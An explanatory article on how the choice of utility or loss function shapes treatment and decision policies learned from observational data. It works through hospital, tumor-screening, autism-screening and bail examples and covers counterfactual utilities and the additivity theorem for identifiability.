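# How the choice of utility function shapes decision policies learned from observational data

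## Data, decisions and the costs of errors

Policy learning uses data to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each case based on its recorded characteristics. A policy might determine which patients get a drug, who gets a place on a training course, or which restaurants an inspector visits. The data are often observational, meaning they come from past cases in which nobody assigned the action at random. They record what people did and what happened next, but not how bad each kind of mistake is, and nobody can pick a best policy without deciding that. Whoever builds the policy does so by choosing a utility function, which gives a number to each combination of action and outcome, with higher numbers for better results. (Many computer scientists use a loss function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Two hospitals with identical records can arrive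 at different policies if their utility functions differ.

### From records to effects

A hypothetical hospital has records of 200 patients who came in with a serious infection, half of them mild cases and half severe. Doctors gave a drug to some of the patients, more often to those with severe cases.

| | Received the drug | Survived | No drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
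| Severe | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 82 (82%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points for mild cases and 10 for severe ones. In the bottom row, it appears to raise the death rate because the people who got it were more likely to die anyway.

A survival model can also make a necessary treatment look unnecessary. A lecture on machine learning and health care from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a patient who lived a long time because of treatment. A model that predicts survival from characteristics at diagnosis, and ignores the treatment that followed, will predict a long life for the next similar patient. A doctor who concluded that this patient needs no treatment would be wrong, because treatment is the reason the earlier patient lived so long.

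What the hospital wants to know is how each patient would fare under each action. Statisticians write $Y(1)$ for the outcome with the drug and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it, here 1 for survival and 0 for death, and call the pair potential outcomes. Every record reveals one of the two and never both. The treatment effect for patients with characteristics $x$ is the average difference between them:

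$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Estimating this average from observational records requires assumptions, which Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) set out in a standard form in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. One is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who got the drug was unrelated to how they would have fared. In the example, severity is recorded, so we can compare patients of equal severity. If the doctors had judged severity by eye and not recorded it, only the bottom row would remain, and data on a million more patients would not fix the problem. Another assumption is overlap, which requires that each kind of patient had a real chance of either action. If every severe case had received the drug, the records would contain no severe case without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also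 assume that there is only one version of the treatment and that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome.

The hospital can check overlap by counting, but it has to use its knowledge of how its doctors decide to argue that there is no hidden confounding.

### The value of a policy

The value of a policy $\pi$ is the average utility that would result from applying it to everyone:

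$$V(\pi) = E[\,u(\pi(X),\, Y(\pi(X)))\,]$$

If survival counts 1, death counts 0 and giving the drug subtracts nothing, a policy's value is its survival rate. In the invented hospital, that rate is 70 percent if nobody gets the drug, 75 percent if only severe cases do and 77.5 percent if everyone does.

Those figures are easy with two kinds of patient and a tidy table. With dozens of characteristics there is no table, and analysts use a score for each patient instead. Inverse-propensity scoring keeps the patients whose actual treatment $D$ agrees with the policy, and counts each one more heavily the less likely that treatment was for a patient like that:

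$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1\{D_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{P(D_i = \pi(X_i)\mid X_i)}\; u(D_i, Y_i)$$

Under the policy of treating only severe cases, the survivors whose treatment matched the policy are the 72 mild patients without the drug and the 48 severe patients with it. Each had an 80 percent chance of the treatment they got, so each counts 1.25 times. The estimate is therefore 150 survivors out of 200, or 75 percent, which is the correct rate. Under the policy of treating everyone, the 19 mild survivors who took the drug count five times each, so if one of them had died, the estimate would be 2.5 points lower. Overlap matters in practice because estimates are less reliable when they depend on treatments that similar patients rarely received.

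A doubly robust score starts instead from a model of the outcome, $\hat m(w,x)$, which predicts how patients with characteristics $x$ fare under action $w$. It then corrects the prediction using the model's errors on patients who really received that action:

$$\hat\Gamma_w = \hat m(w,X) + \frac{1\{D = w\}}{\hat P(D = w\mid X)}\,\bigl(Y - \hat m(w,X)\bigr)$$

Suppose the outcome model predicts that 55 percent of severe cases survive on the drug, when the true figure is 60. The 80 severe patients who took it did 5 points better than predicted, and the weights make them represent all 100, so the average score is 60. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst puts the chance of treatment at 50 percent instead of 80. The prediction errors average zero, and they still do after the wrong weight is applied. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 63 percent. The method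 is called doubly robust because, as *A Tutorial on Doubly Robust Learning for Causal Inference* (2024) explains, only one of the two models needs to be right. Neither model can correct for hidden confounding, since both use only recorded characteristics.

To learn a policy, an analyst searches a set of permitted policies for the one with the highest estimated value. The set might contain only short decision trees that a paramedic can memorize, or only policies that fit a budget. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning* (published in *Econometrica* in 2021 as *Policy Learning with Observational Data*), proved a bound on the regret of policies learned this way with doubly robust scores. Regret is the utility lost by using the learned policy instead of the best permitted one. Under their conditions, it is at most of the order of $\sqrt{VC(\Pi)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records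 and $VC(\Pi)$ measures how flexible the permitted policies are. Four times as many records halve the bound, and simpler policies need fewer records for the same bound. The result holds even when the true treatment probabilities are unknown, as is normal with observational data.

Athey and Wager explicitly interpret the outcome $Y$ as a utility, for instance the benefit to a patient minus the cost of treatment. Someone has therefore decided how to weigh benefits against costs before the algorithm starts, and the guarantee is relative to that decision. A policy can have almost no regret under a utility function that nobody affected would endorse.

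The policy that scores best in a search is also partly the one that happened to suit this batch of records. *Policy Learning I*, an online tutorial, deals with this by learning the policy on one half of the records and estimating its value on the other half.

### When treating is worthwhile

Now let the drug have a cost. Say that survival is worth $u_g$ and that giving the drug costs $c$, which covers money, side effects and discomfort. Write $m(1,x)$ and $m(0,x)$ for the chance of survival with and without it. Treating a patient yields $u_g\,m(1,x) - c$ on average, and not treating yields $u_g\,m(0,x)$. The difference between the chances of survival is the treatment effect, so treating is at least as good when

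$$u_g\,\tau(x) \ge c$$

Ben-Michael and colleagues give this rule as the standard case, then consider utilities that also depend on the unobserved outcome. An analyst estimates $\tau(x)$ from the records and supplies $u_g$ and $c$ from elsewhere.

Suppose the hospital's patients fall into three groups of equal size, and the drug raises their survival by 2, 5 and 10 percentage points respectively. If the cost is measured in the same unit, a cost of 3 points means that treating 100 patients does as much damage in total as three deaths.

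| Group | Effect on survival | Net gain if treating costs 3 | Net gain if treating costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −6 |
| B | 5 | +2 | −3 |
| C | 10 | +7 | +2 |

The best policy treats B and C when the cost is 3 points, but only C when the cost is 8 points. The records and the estimated effects are the same in both cases.

Using the wrong treatment cost can make a policy worse than never prescribing the drug. If treating costs 8 and the hospital still treats both B and C, it loses 3 points on B and gains 2 on C, for a net loss of 1. The reverse mistake is milder here. If treating costs 3 and only C gets the drug, the hospital still collects 7 of the 9 available points. Doctors who put the cost at 2.5 and 4.5 can still agree on the policy, because any figure between 2 and 5 leads to the same one. Where effects vary smoothly from patient to patient, each change in the cost changes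 the decision for some patients, though perhaps not many.

The cost can also vary from case to case, and a fuller version of *Policy Learning I* writes it as $c(x)$. In a credit card example from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses 20 dollars by refusing an honest one, because this annoys the customer. Approving an honest purchase earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one costs it the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a 50-dollar purchase once the chance of fraud reaches 23 percent, and a 1,000-dollar purchase once it reaches about 4 percent, so most of the large purchases it refuses may well be honest.

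Attitudes to error also matter when the estimate of the effect is noisy. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews the econometric work on this, including a 2012 analysis by Tetenov of planners who must adopt or reject a new treatment for everybody. Tetenov's planner gives losses from adopting a worse treatment $K$ times as much weight as losses from rejecting a better one. With $K = 1$, the planner should adopt whenever the estimated gain is above zero. With a larger $K$, the estimated gain must exceed a threshold proportional to its standard error. That threshold falls to zero with unlimited data, whereas the cost $c$ stays the same because it does not come from uncertainty about the effect.

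### From four costs to a threshold

Many policies in use act on a predicted risk rather than an estimated effect. For example, a surgeon operates on a tumor if it is likely enough to be cancerous. The threshold depends on how good or bad each of four outcomes is: a sick patient gets the intervention (true positive), a healthy patient gets it (false positive), a sick patient goes without it (false negative), or a healthy patient goes without it (true negative).

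For a patient with risk $p$, intervening costs $p\,C_{TP} + (1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and holding back costs $p\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,C_{TN}$. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,(C_{FN} - C_{TP}) \ge (1-p)\,(C_{FP} - C_{TN})$$

The bracket on the left is the benefit $B$ of intervening on someone who is sick. The bracket on the right is the harm $H$ of intervening on someone who is not. Solving for $p$ gives the decision threshold:

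$$t = \frac{H}{H + B} = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{(C_{FP} - C_{TN}) + (C_{FN} - C_{TP})}$$

This reasoning is the same as before, but it adds the strong simplifying assumption that every sick patient gains the same amount from the intervention. That may be reasonable for an early tumor. It fails when treatment can no longer help the patients at highest risk, and a policy that ranks people by risk will then treat the wrong ones.

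Only the ratio of $B$ to $H$ matters. Elkan points out that multiplying all four costs by the same positive number changes no decision, so the costs can be in dollars, deaths or any other unit. Adding the same amount to all four changes no decision either. If correct decisions cost nothing and a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+r)$, which is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad. An analyst who picks the model or the threshold with the highest accuracy is assuming that they are equally bad, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note about clinical prediction in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

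Analysts can easily get costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan's example is a cost table that came with a well-known set of German credit records. It assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. The 5 is money lost, but the 1 is profit the bank never made, since refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is. The table still gives the right threshold for refusing a loan, a default risk of 1 in 6, because only the difference between lending and refusing matters. But an analyst who also enters a gain of 1 for every repaid loan counts the same profit twice, which moves the threshold to 2 in 7.

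### Ovarian tumors

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. It measures cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. A false negative has a cost of 95, because late diagnosis and surgery by a non-specialist are dangerous. A true positive still has a cost of 15, since some women do badly despite early treatment. A false positive has a cost of 5, for the complications of operating on a benign tumor, and a true negative has a cost of 0, because the ultrasound scan is very safe. The benefit of catching a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, or 16 times the cost of an unneeded operation, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 percent.

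Wynants and colleagues also report the share of malignant tumors and the share of benign tumors that the model classifies correctly at a range of thresholds. In their data, 41 percent of the tumors were malignant. For 1,000 women with that proportion of malignant tumors, the reported rates and the four costs give the following results.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Unneeded interventions | Total errors | Deaths and severe illness |
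|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 80 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 105 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 143 |

The 31 percent threshold minimizes misclassification in this dataset. It makes 100 fewer errors than the 6 percent threshold, but 25 more women die or fall severely ill. Anyone who compared the two by accuracy would therefore choose the one that is worse when errors are weighted by the harm they cause. Being close to 6 percent matters more than hitting it exactly, since a 10 percent threshold also gives about 80 cases of severe harm.

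Minimizing misclassification treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so by the formula the threshold should be 50 percent, but in the table it is 31. The difference probably arises because the model underestimates risk in this range. Raising the threshold from 31 to 50 percent means leaving alone about 79 more women per 1,000, of whom about 49 have cancer. The model gave these women risks between 31 and 50 percent, but about 62 percent of them have cancer. The best threshold for the model's scores is therefore below 50 percent.

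### Autism screening

Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, give a more recent example of a threshold found by search. They combined two public sets of autism-screening questionnaires, 7,129 records in all, and trained a model to predict a positive result from age, sex, family history of autism and jaundice at birth. A positive result on the short questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and they warn against any clinical use. They searched for the threshold with the lowest cost at each of five cost ratios, which ranged from treating both errors as equally bad to treating a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

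| Missed case : false alarm | Threshold by formula | Threshold by search | Share of records above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 29% |
| 2:1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 49% |
| 5:1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 10:1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 87% |
| 20:1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 87% |

The last column follows from the precision and recall that Ben Ammar and Karamti report, given that 35.5 percent of the records carry a positive result. Depending on the cost ratio, the same model flags anywhere from under a third of people to nearly nine in ten. Almost all of that change happens between 1:1 and 5:1. Raising the ratio from 5:1 to 20:1 changes the decision for fewer than one record in a hundred.

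This also explains the oddest figure in the table, the threshold of 0.02 where the formula gives 0.09. The model assigns very few records a risk between 0.02 and 0.14, so every threshold in that range produces nearly the same decisions at nearly the same cost, and small chance differences in the sample can determine which one the search selects. Wynants and colleagues point out more generally that a threshold chosen from data would differ in another sample from the same population, especially when the sample is small.

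Miscalibration can also make the two columns differ. The formula assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 20 percent of the cases it gives a 20 percent risk turn out positive, and likewise for every other level of risk. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this assumption fails, the best policy available from the model's scores alone is to correct each score to the frequency observed at that score and then apply the formula's threshold. If the observed frequency never falls as the score rises, leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to the score at which the observed frequency crosses $t$ works equally well. For example, if records with a score of 0.14 turned out positive 17 percent of the time, 0.14 would be the correct threshold for a ratio of 5:1.

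In the autism model, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency was only about 2 percentage points, which could explain the difference between 0.14 and 0.17 but is a poor explanation for the difference between 0.02 and 0.09. A model also does not have to be calibrated everywhere. Flores and colleagues observe that, for a single known threshold, it is enough for cases' scores to fall on the same side of the threshold as their actual risks.

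So a threshold found by search reflects the model's flaws and the luck of the sample as well as the costs. Someone who saw only the 0.02 threshold and applied the formula in reverse would conclude that the screeners considered a missed case 49 times as bad as a false alarm, although the ratios actually used were 10 and 20. Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities from the records as they are, then applying the costs explicitly. This also avoids retraining the model when people change their minds about the costs.

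The costs depend partly on facts. The 95, the 15 and the 5 in the ovarian example are estimates of how often women die or fall severely ill, and better records would make them more accurate, along with the estimated risks and effects. But counting a death and a severe complication as equally bad was a choice, as was leaving out the months of fear that can follow a false alarm. Whether finding one cancer justifies 16 unneeded operations is also a judgment, which more records cannot settle. People can make it by asking patients, by studying what doctors have accepted in the past, or by default, as when an analyst maximizes accuracy and so counts one unneeded operation as being as bad as one missed cancer.

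## Theory: which utilities can be estimated from past records

The examples so far use standard utilities, which depend only on the action taken and the outcome that followed. Under such a utility, a patient who dies after taking a drug counts the same whether the drug killed them or they would have died without it. Many people think it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. To build that view into a policy, an analyst needs a counterfactual utility, which also depends on what would have happened under another action. But nobody observes what would have happened, and for many counterfactual utilities no amount of data is enough to identify the best policy.

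### Four types of patient

With two actions and two outcomes, there are four types of patient. Statisticians call them principal strata.

| Type | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Survives | Dies |
| Harmed | Dies | Survives |
| Survives anyway | Survives | Survives |
| Dies anyway | Dies | Dies |

A single record narrows a patient's type down to two possibilities. A patient who took the drug and survived was either helped or would have survived anyway, and one who took it and died was either harmed or would have died anyway. A randomized trial has the same limitation, because random assignment removes confounding but each patient still gets only one of the two treatments.

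Survival rates narrow the possibilities a little further. In the hypothetical hospital, 60 percent of severe cases survive with the drug and 50 percent survive without it. The 60 percent includes the patients the drug helps and those who would survive either way, while the 50 percent includes that second group and the patients the drug would harm. Many mixtures of these groups fit the figures, including the following three for 100 severe cases.

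| | Nobody harmed | The two outcomes unrelated | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmed | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Survive anyway | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Die anyway | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Survive with the drug** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Survive without it** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On the left, the drug saves a few people and hurts nobody. On the right, it kills 40 people and saves 50. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, no matter how many patients it treated.

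Write $h(x)$ for the share of patients with characteristics $x$ whom the drug would harm. As before, $m(1,x)$ and $m(0,x)$ are the survival rates with and without the drug, and $\tau(x)$ is the difference between them. Then

$$\max\{0,\,-\tau(x)\} \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; \min\{m(0,x),\; 1-m(1,x)\}$$

The upper limit holds because a harmed patient would survive without the drug and die with it, so harmed patients cannot outnumber the patients who would survive without it or those who would die with it. Every value in the range fits the survival rates. Statisticians call a quantity like $h(x)$ partially identified, because even unlimited data would only place it within a range.

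### Counting harm separately

Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a counterfactual utility with three numbers. Treating a patient whom the drug helps gains $u_g$, treating one whom it harms loses $u_l$, and every treatment costs $c$. Setting $u_l$ above $u_g$ expresses the principle "do no harm". (Statisticians disagree about whether such a preference is rational, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can estimate its consequences.)

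The average gain from treating patients with characteristics $x$ is $u_g$ times the share helped, minus $u_l$ times the share harmed, minus $c$. The drug adds the helped patients to the survivors and removes the harmed ones, so the treatment effect $\tau(x)$ is the share helped minus the share harmed. The share helped is therefore $\tau(x) + h(x)$, and the average gain is

$$G(x) = u_g\,\tau(x) + (u_g - u_l)\,h(x) - c$$

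If $u_g$ and $u_l$ are equal, the middle term is zero and the rule is the same as for a standard utility, which is to treat when $u_g\,\tau(x) \ge c$. Otherwise the rule also depends on $h(x)$. The analyst can estimate $\tau(x)$ from the records and can ask people for $u_g$, $u_l$ and $c$, but neither source supplies $h(x)$.

Suppose harming a patient counts twice as much as helping one, so $u_g = 1$ and $u_l = 2$, and the drug is free. For severe cases the gain is $0.1 - h$, which is +0.1 if the drug harms nobody, −0.1 if it harms 20 percent and −0.3 if it harms 40 percent. Without knowing $h$, the hospital cannot tell whether the drug does more good than harm under this utility.

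### Guarding against the worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this problem by calculating how much each policy could lose, in the worst case, relative to a comparison policy, and choosing the policy whose worst-case loss is smallest. This is a minimax rule, since it minimizes a maximum. They consider three comparisons: treating everyone, treating no one, and the best possible policy, which is the one the hospital would choose if it knew $h(x)$. For the severe cases, the greatest possible losses are as follows.

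| Compared with | If the hospital treats | If it does not treat | Smaller worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating everyone | 0 | 0.1 | Treat |
| Treating no one | 0.3 | 0 | Do not treat |
| The best possible policy | 0.3 | 0.1 | Do not treat |

The zeros arise because a hospital that does the same as the comparison policy cannot lose anything relative to it. In the bottom row, treating could be wrong by 0.3 and not treating could be wrong by 0.1.

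The choice of comparison policy is a value judgment, like the choice of $u_g$, $u_l$ and $c$. Two hospitals with the same records and the same view of harm might each use their current practice as the baseline and decide to keep it, even if one gives the drug to every severe case and the other has never used it. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to heart catheterization, the learned rules varied substantially with both the utility and the comparison policy.

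How much the choice of comparison matters depends on how heavily harming a patient is weighted relative to helping one. For these survival rates, all three comparisons favor treating as long as $u_l$ is below 1.25 times $u_g$. Above 1.5 times, only the comparison with treating everyone favors it. If $u_l$ is twice $u_g$ and half the patients survive without the drug, the drug would have to raise survival to 67 percent for the comparison with the best possible policy to favor treating, and to 75 percent for the comparison with treating no one to favor it.

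Among mild cases, 95 percent survive with the drug and 90 percent without it. Since only 5 percent die on the drug, it can harm at most 5 percent, and the average gain over treating no one lies between 0 and +0.05. A hospital that used this comparison would therefore give the drug to mild cases and withhold it from severe ones, although the drug raises survival twice as much in severe cases. The hospital would have no evidence that the drug harms severe cases more often, only that it could, because more of them die on it.

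The *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities"* shows that an analyst who picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility still chooses a comparison implicitly, through how untreated patients are scored. If they all score 0, the result is the same as comparing with treating no one. If they instead score $+u_l$ when the drug would have harmed them and $-u_g$ when it would have helped, the result is the same as comparing with treating everyone. Each type of patient gains or loses the same amount from treatment under both ways of scoring. The choice between them therefore wouldn't affect a policy that maximizes average utility, but it does affect one that maximizes worst-case utility.

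The supplement also restates the problem without $u_g$ and $u_l$. The hospital sets a ceiling on the share of patients harmed by the treatment it gives them, then tries to miss as few as possible of the patients it could help. A committee may find it easier to agree on a ceiling than on how many times worse it is to harm someone. The share harmed is still unknown, though. To guarantee that it stayed under the ceiling, the hospital would have to assume that the drug harms 40 percent of the severe cases it treats.

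Athey and Wager's bound on regret for standard utilities shrinks toward zero as records accumulate. For some other utilities, more records help only up to a point. The supplement reports simulated trials with between 100 and 10,000 patients, in which the researchers knew every patient's type. As the trials grew, the learned policy's regret kept falling when harming and helping counted equally, but fell and then leveled off when they did not.

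### Assuming the missing number

The hospital can also get an answer by making an assumption about how a patient's two outcomes are related. The simplest is that the drug never harms anyone. Then $h$ is zero, the gain for severe cases is +0.1 and the hospital should treat them. But $u_l$ then has no effect, so this is an odd assumption for someone who chose a counterfactual utility to be careful about harm.

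*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more flexible assumption. The analyst specifies a correlation between the two potential outcomes among patients with the same characteristics, along with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. The survival rates then determine the share harmed. In the example, a correlation of zero implies that the drug harms 20 percent of severe cases. The gain is positive only when the correlation exceeds about 0.4, so the hospital's decision depends on whether it does, and the hospital's records contain no information about that.

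Combining a trial with observational data can also narrow the range, as Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They add that worst-case rules can be too cautious or fail to produce a recommendation, and that the problem often gets worse with more than two treatments.

### The additivity theorem

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, take a different approach and ask which counterfactual utilities the records are sufficient for. They write in terms of losses, and call the average loss of a policy its risk. Their theorem assumes no hidden confounding and overlap, as before. It proves that the difference in risk between any two policies is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, if and only if the loss is additive in the potential outcomes:

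$$\ell(d;\,y_0,\dots,y_{K-1},\,x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \omega_k(d,\,y_k,\,x) \;+\; \varpi(y_0,\dots,y_{K-1},\,x)$$

Here $d$ is the action taken, $K$ is the number of possible actions and $y_k$ is the outcome under action $k$. Each $\omega_k$ may depend on the action taken and on only one potential outcome. The last term, $\varpi$, may combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it must be the same whichever action is taken. If the loss can be written without that term, the risk of each policy is identifiable, as well as the differences in risk between policies.

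Additivity is enough because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each of those averages involves the outcome under only one action. The analyst can estimate each average from the records because some patients with the same characteristics received that action. The term $\varpi$ cancels when the analyst compares two policies.

The table of 100 severe cases shows why nothing else works. Moving from the left column to the right replaces 40 patients who survive anyway and 40 who die anyway with 40 whom the drug helps and 40 whom it harms. This swap doesn't change the survival rates, so it doesn't change the records. The records can therefore determine the gain from treating only if the swap leaves that gain unchanged. This means that treating one helped and one harmed patient must be worth exactly as much, in total, as treating one patient who survives anyway and one who dies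 anyway. Koch and Imai's proof extends this argument to any finite number of actions and outcomes, and shows that a loss difference unaffected by every such swap has to be a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

For Ben-Michael and colleagues' utility, the condition is $(u_g - c) + (-u_l - c) = -c - c$, which holds only when $u_g = u_l$. Harm can still outweigh help if treatment that makes no difference also counts as a loss. Suppose that $u_g$ and $u_l$ are both 1.5 and that $c$, the loss from treating anyone, is 0.5. Treating a helped patient then gains 1, treating a harmed one loses 2, and treating anyone else loses 0.5. The gain for severe cases is −0.35 in every column of the table, so the hospital should not treat them. The 2-to-1 ratio is the same as before, but the hospital now also objects to giving the drug to people whose survival does not depend on it, and that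 objection would need a separate defense.

Koch and colleagues prove that additivity amounts to not caring how a patient's outcomes under different actions are related. Anyone with an additive utility must see the same advantage in giving the drug whether it saves 10 people and harms nobody or saves 50 and kills 40. A doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously would find this hard to accept. Without additivity, the doctor must either work with a range of possible gains or make an assumption about the missing number.

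The condition is easy to check. Koch and Imai turn it into a set of linear equations, which an analyst can solve for a proposed loss function before collecting any data.

Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two actions, every additive utility ranks policies in the same way as some standard utility. Suppose a doctor feels regret, worth 1 unit, whenever the patient would have survived under the action not taken. The outcome the doctor misses by choosing one action is the outcome they would have gotten by choosing the other. An analyst can therefore add 1 whenever the patient survives, instead of subtracting 1 for a missed survival, and every comparison between policies stays the same. Regret may describe well what the doctor cares about, but a larger reward for survival would lead to the same decisions.

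### Release, supervise or detain

With three or more actions, this equivalence does not always hold. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release a defendant before trial, release them under supervision (such as electronic monitoring), or detain them. The utility function subtracts 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. For simplicity, they assume that a detained defendant commits no crime. In their invented population, 40 percent of defendants would commit no crime if released, and 45 percent would commit none if supervised.

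With those penalties alone, detention is the best action for everyone. Koch and Imai then add a regret term for unnecessary harshness. The penalty for detaining a defendant rises by $r$ for each milder action that would also have prevented a crime, and the penalty for supervising a defendant rises by $r/10$ if the defendant would have committed no crime when released.

| Action | Average cost of crime | Cost of the action | Average regret | Total |
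|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Supervise | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.04*r* | 0.58 + 0.04*r* |
| Detain | 0 | 0.30 | 0.85*r* | 0.30 + 0.85*r* |

Detention is still best if $r$ is below about 0.35, supervision from there to 0.5, and release above 0.5. All these figures are identifiable because each regret involves only one outcome that did not happen, and the judge's records show how often similar defendants stay out of trouble under each action.

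No standard utility can reproduce this loss function in general. A regret can be turned into a reward only if it is the same amount whichever alternative the judge chose. Here, the regret for a missed chance to release someone is $r/10$ under supervision and $r$ under detention. An analyst could get the right answer for this population by raising the loss assigned to detention from $0.3$ to $0.3 + 0.85r$. But the 0.85 reflects how these defendants would behave, so that loss would be wrong in a city where a smaller share of defendants would stay out of trouble.

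Koch and Imai describe the difference in terms of accuracy, which is whether the chosen action led to a good outcome, and difficulty, which is how many of the other actions would have done so too. Suppose a judge supervises two defendants and neither commits a crime, but only one of them would also have committed no crime if released. A standard utility gives the judge equal credit for both, while a loss that includes difficulty gives more credit for the defendant who needed the supervision. It can do so only on average, since nobody knows which defendant is which. Difficulty changes the ranking of policies only if its weight depends on the action taken. If every missed alternative carries the same regret whatever the judge did, a standard utility is again sufficient.

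*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines bail decisions in Utah with four possible actions: release, low cash bail, high cash bail and detention without bail. If the only outcome is whether the person is rearrested, a standard utility needs eight numbers, while an unrestricted counterfactual utility needs 64, one for each action under each combination of the four potential outcomes. The paper reduces this number by using an additive utility with a regret weight between 0 and 1 for each alternative action and its outcome. If those weights do not depend on the judge's choice, Koch and Imai's result implies that a standard utility would rank policies the same way.

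The Utah setting makes one of the theorem's assumptions unusually believable. Judges made these decisions from paper files without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained the same files, including the police officers' written accounts of each arrest. This leaves much less room for hidden confounding than in a hospital, where doctors can see the patient and researchers cannot.

A non-additive version of Koch and Imai's example adds a penalty $p$ whenever the judge's choice between release and supervision causes a crime, meaning that the defendant offends under the chosen option but would not have under the other. The penalty depends on two potential outcomes at once. In their invented population, 25 percent of defendants offend only if released and 20 percent only if supervised. With $r = 0.6$ and $p = 2$, detention is the best action, with an expected loss of 0.81 against 1.00 for supervision.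 If instead 5 percent offended only if released and nobody offended only if supervised, the records would be identical, but supervision would be the best action, with a loss of about 0.60.

If the judge assumes that supervision never provokes a crime, only this second population fits. Koch and Imai prove more generally that when there are two possible outcomes, and the actions can be ordered so that nobody does worse under a later one, every counterfactual loss is additive for the types of people that this ordering does not rule out.

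### Ranking outcomes instead of scoring them

Some people can say which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. In heart-failure trials, for example, death is worse than a stroke, which is worse than hospitalization. A common method, the win ratio, pairs treated patients with untreated ones and compares each pair on death first. If both survived, it compares them on stroke, then on hospitalization if they are still tied.

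*Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn policies. Ideally, one would compare each patient's outcomes with and without treatment. The paper proves that the average of these comparisons is generally not identifiable, even from a randomized trial. The exception is a preference that equals the difference between two scores, which is again an additive utility. The paper therefore compares treated patients with untreated patients who have the same recorded characteristics. Its policy is to treat when the treated patient's outcome is preferred more often than the untreated patient's.

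The substitute can give the opposite answer to the original question. For example, three patients with identical records might have the following recovery scores, where higher is better.

| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |

Treatment improves the outcome for two of the three patients. But if we compare every treated score with every untreated score, treatment wins three of the nine comparisons and loses six. Parnas and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the recorded characteristics include everything that affects how a treated patient compares with an untreated one. In this example, a blood test that distinguished patient 3 from the others would be enough to make them agree. The methods also agree if a patient's two outcomes are unrelated once the recorded characteristics are known, which Parnas and colleagues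 consider unlikely. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work by Even and Josse showing that the traditional win ratio, which ignores patients' characteristics, can reverse treatment recommendations when patients differ.

Parnas and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew both outcomes for everyone. In one experiment, most people did better with one treatment, but the average outcome was better with the other. Another experiment used the characteristics of 5,871 pupils from a Tennessee trial of small classes, with simulated outcomes and a preference that ranked staying in the study above math scores. In both experiments, policies learned from comparisons satisfied the stated preference better than policies learned from averages. Correlation between a person's two outcomes badly distorted the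 estimates of how good a policy was, but had little effect on which policy the method learned. This small effect on the learned policy is encouraging, but it depends on the kinds of populations they simulated, and the example of the three patients above shows that it cannot hold everywhere.

Someone who ranks outcomes also still has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose a treatment doubles the death rate from 2 to 4 percent but cuts hospitalization among survivors from 40 to 10 percent, and nobody has a stroke. A treated patient then does better than an untreated one in about 36 percent of comparisons and worse in about 10 percent, so the method favors treatment. Death takes priority within each pair, but most pairs tie on death, so hospitalization decides the overall result. A doctor who chose this ranking to put survival first would get a policy that causes 2 extra deaths per 100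 patients in exchange for fewer hospital stays.

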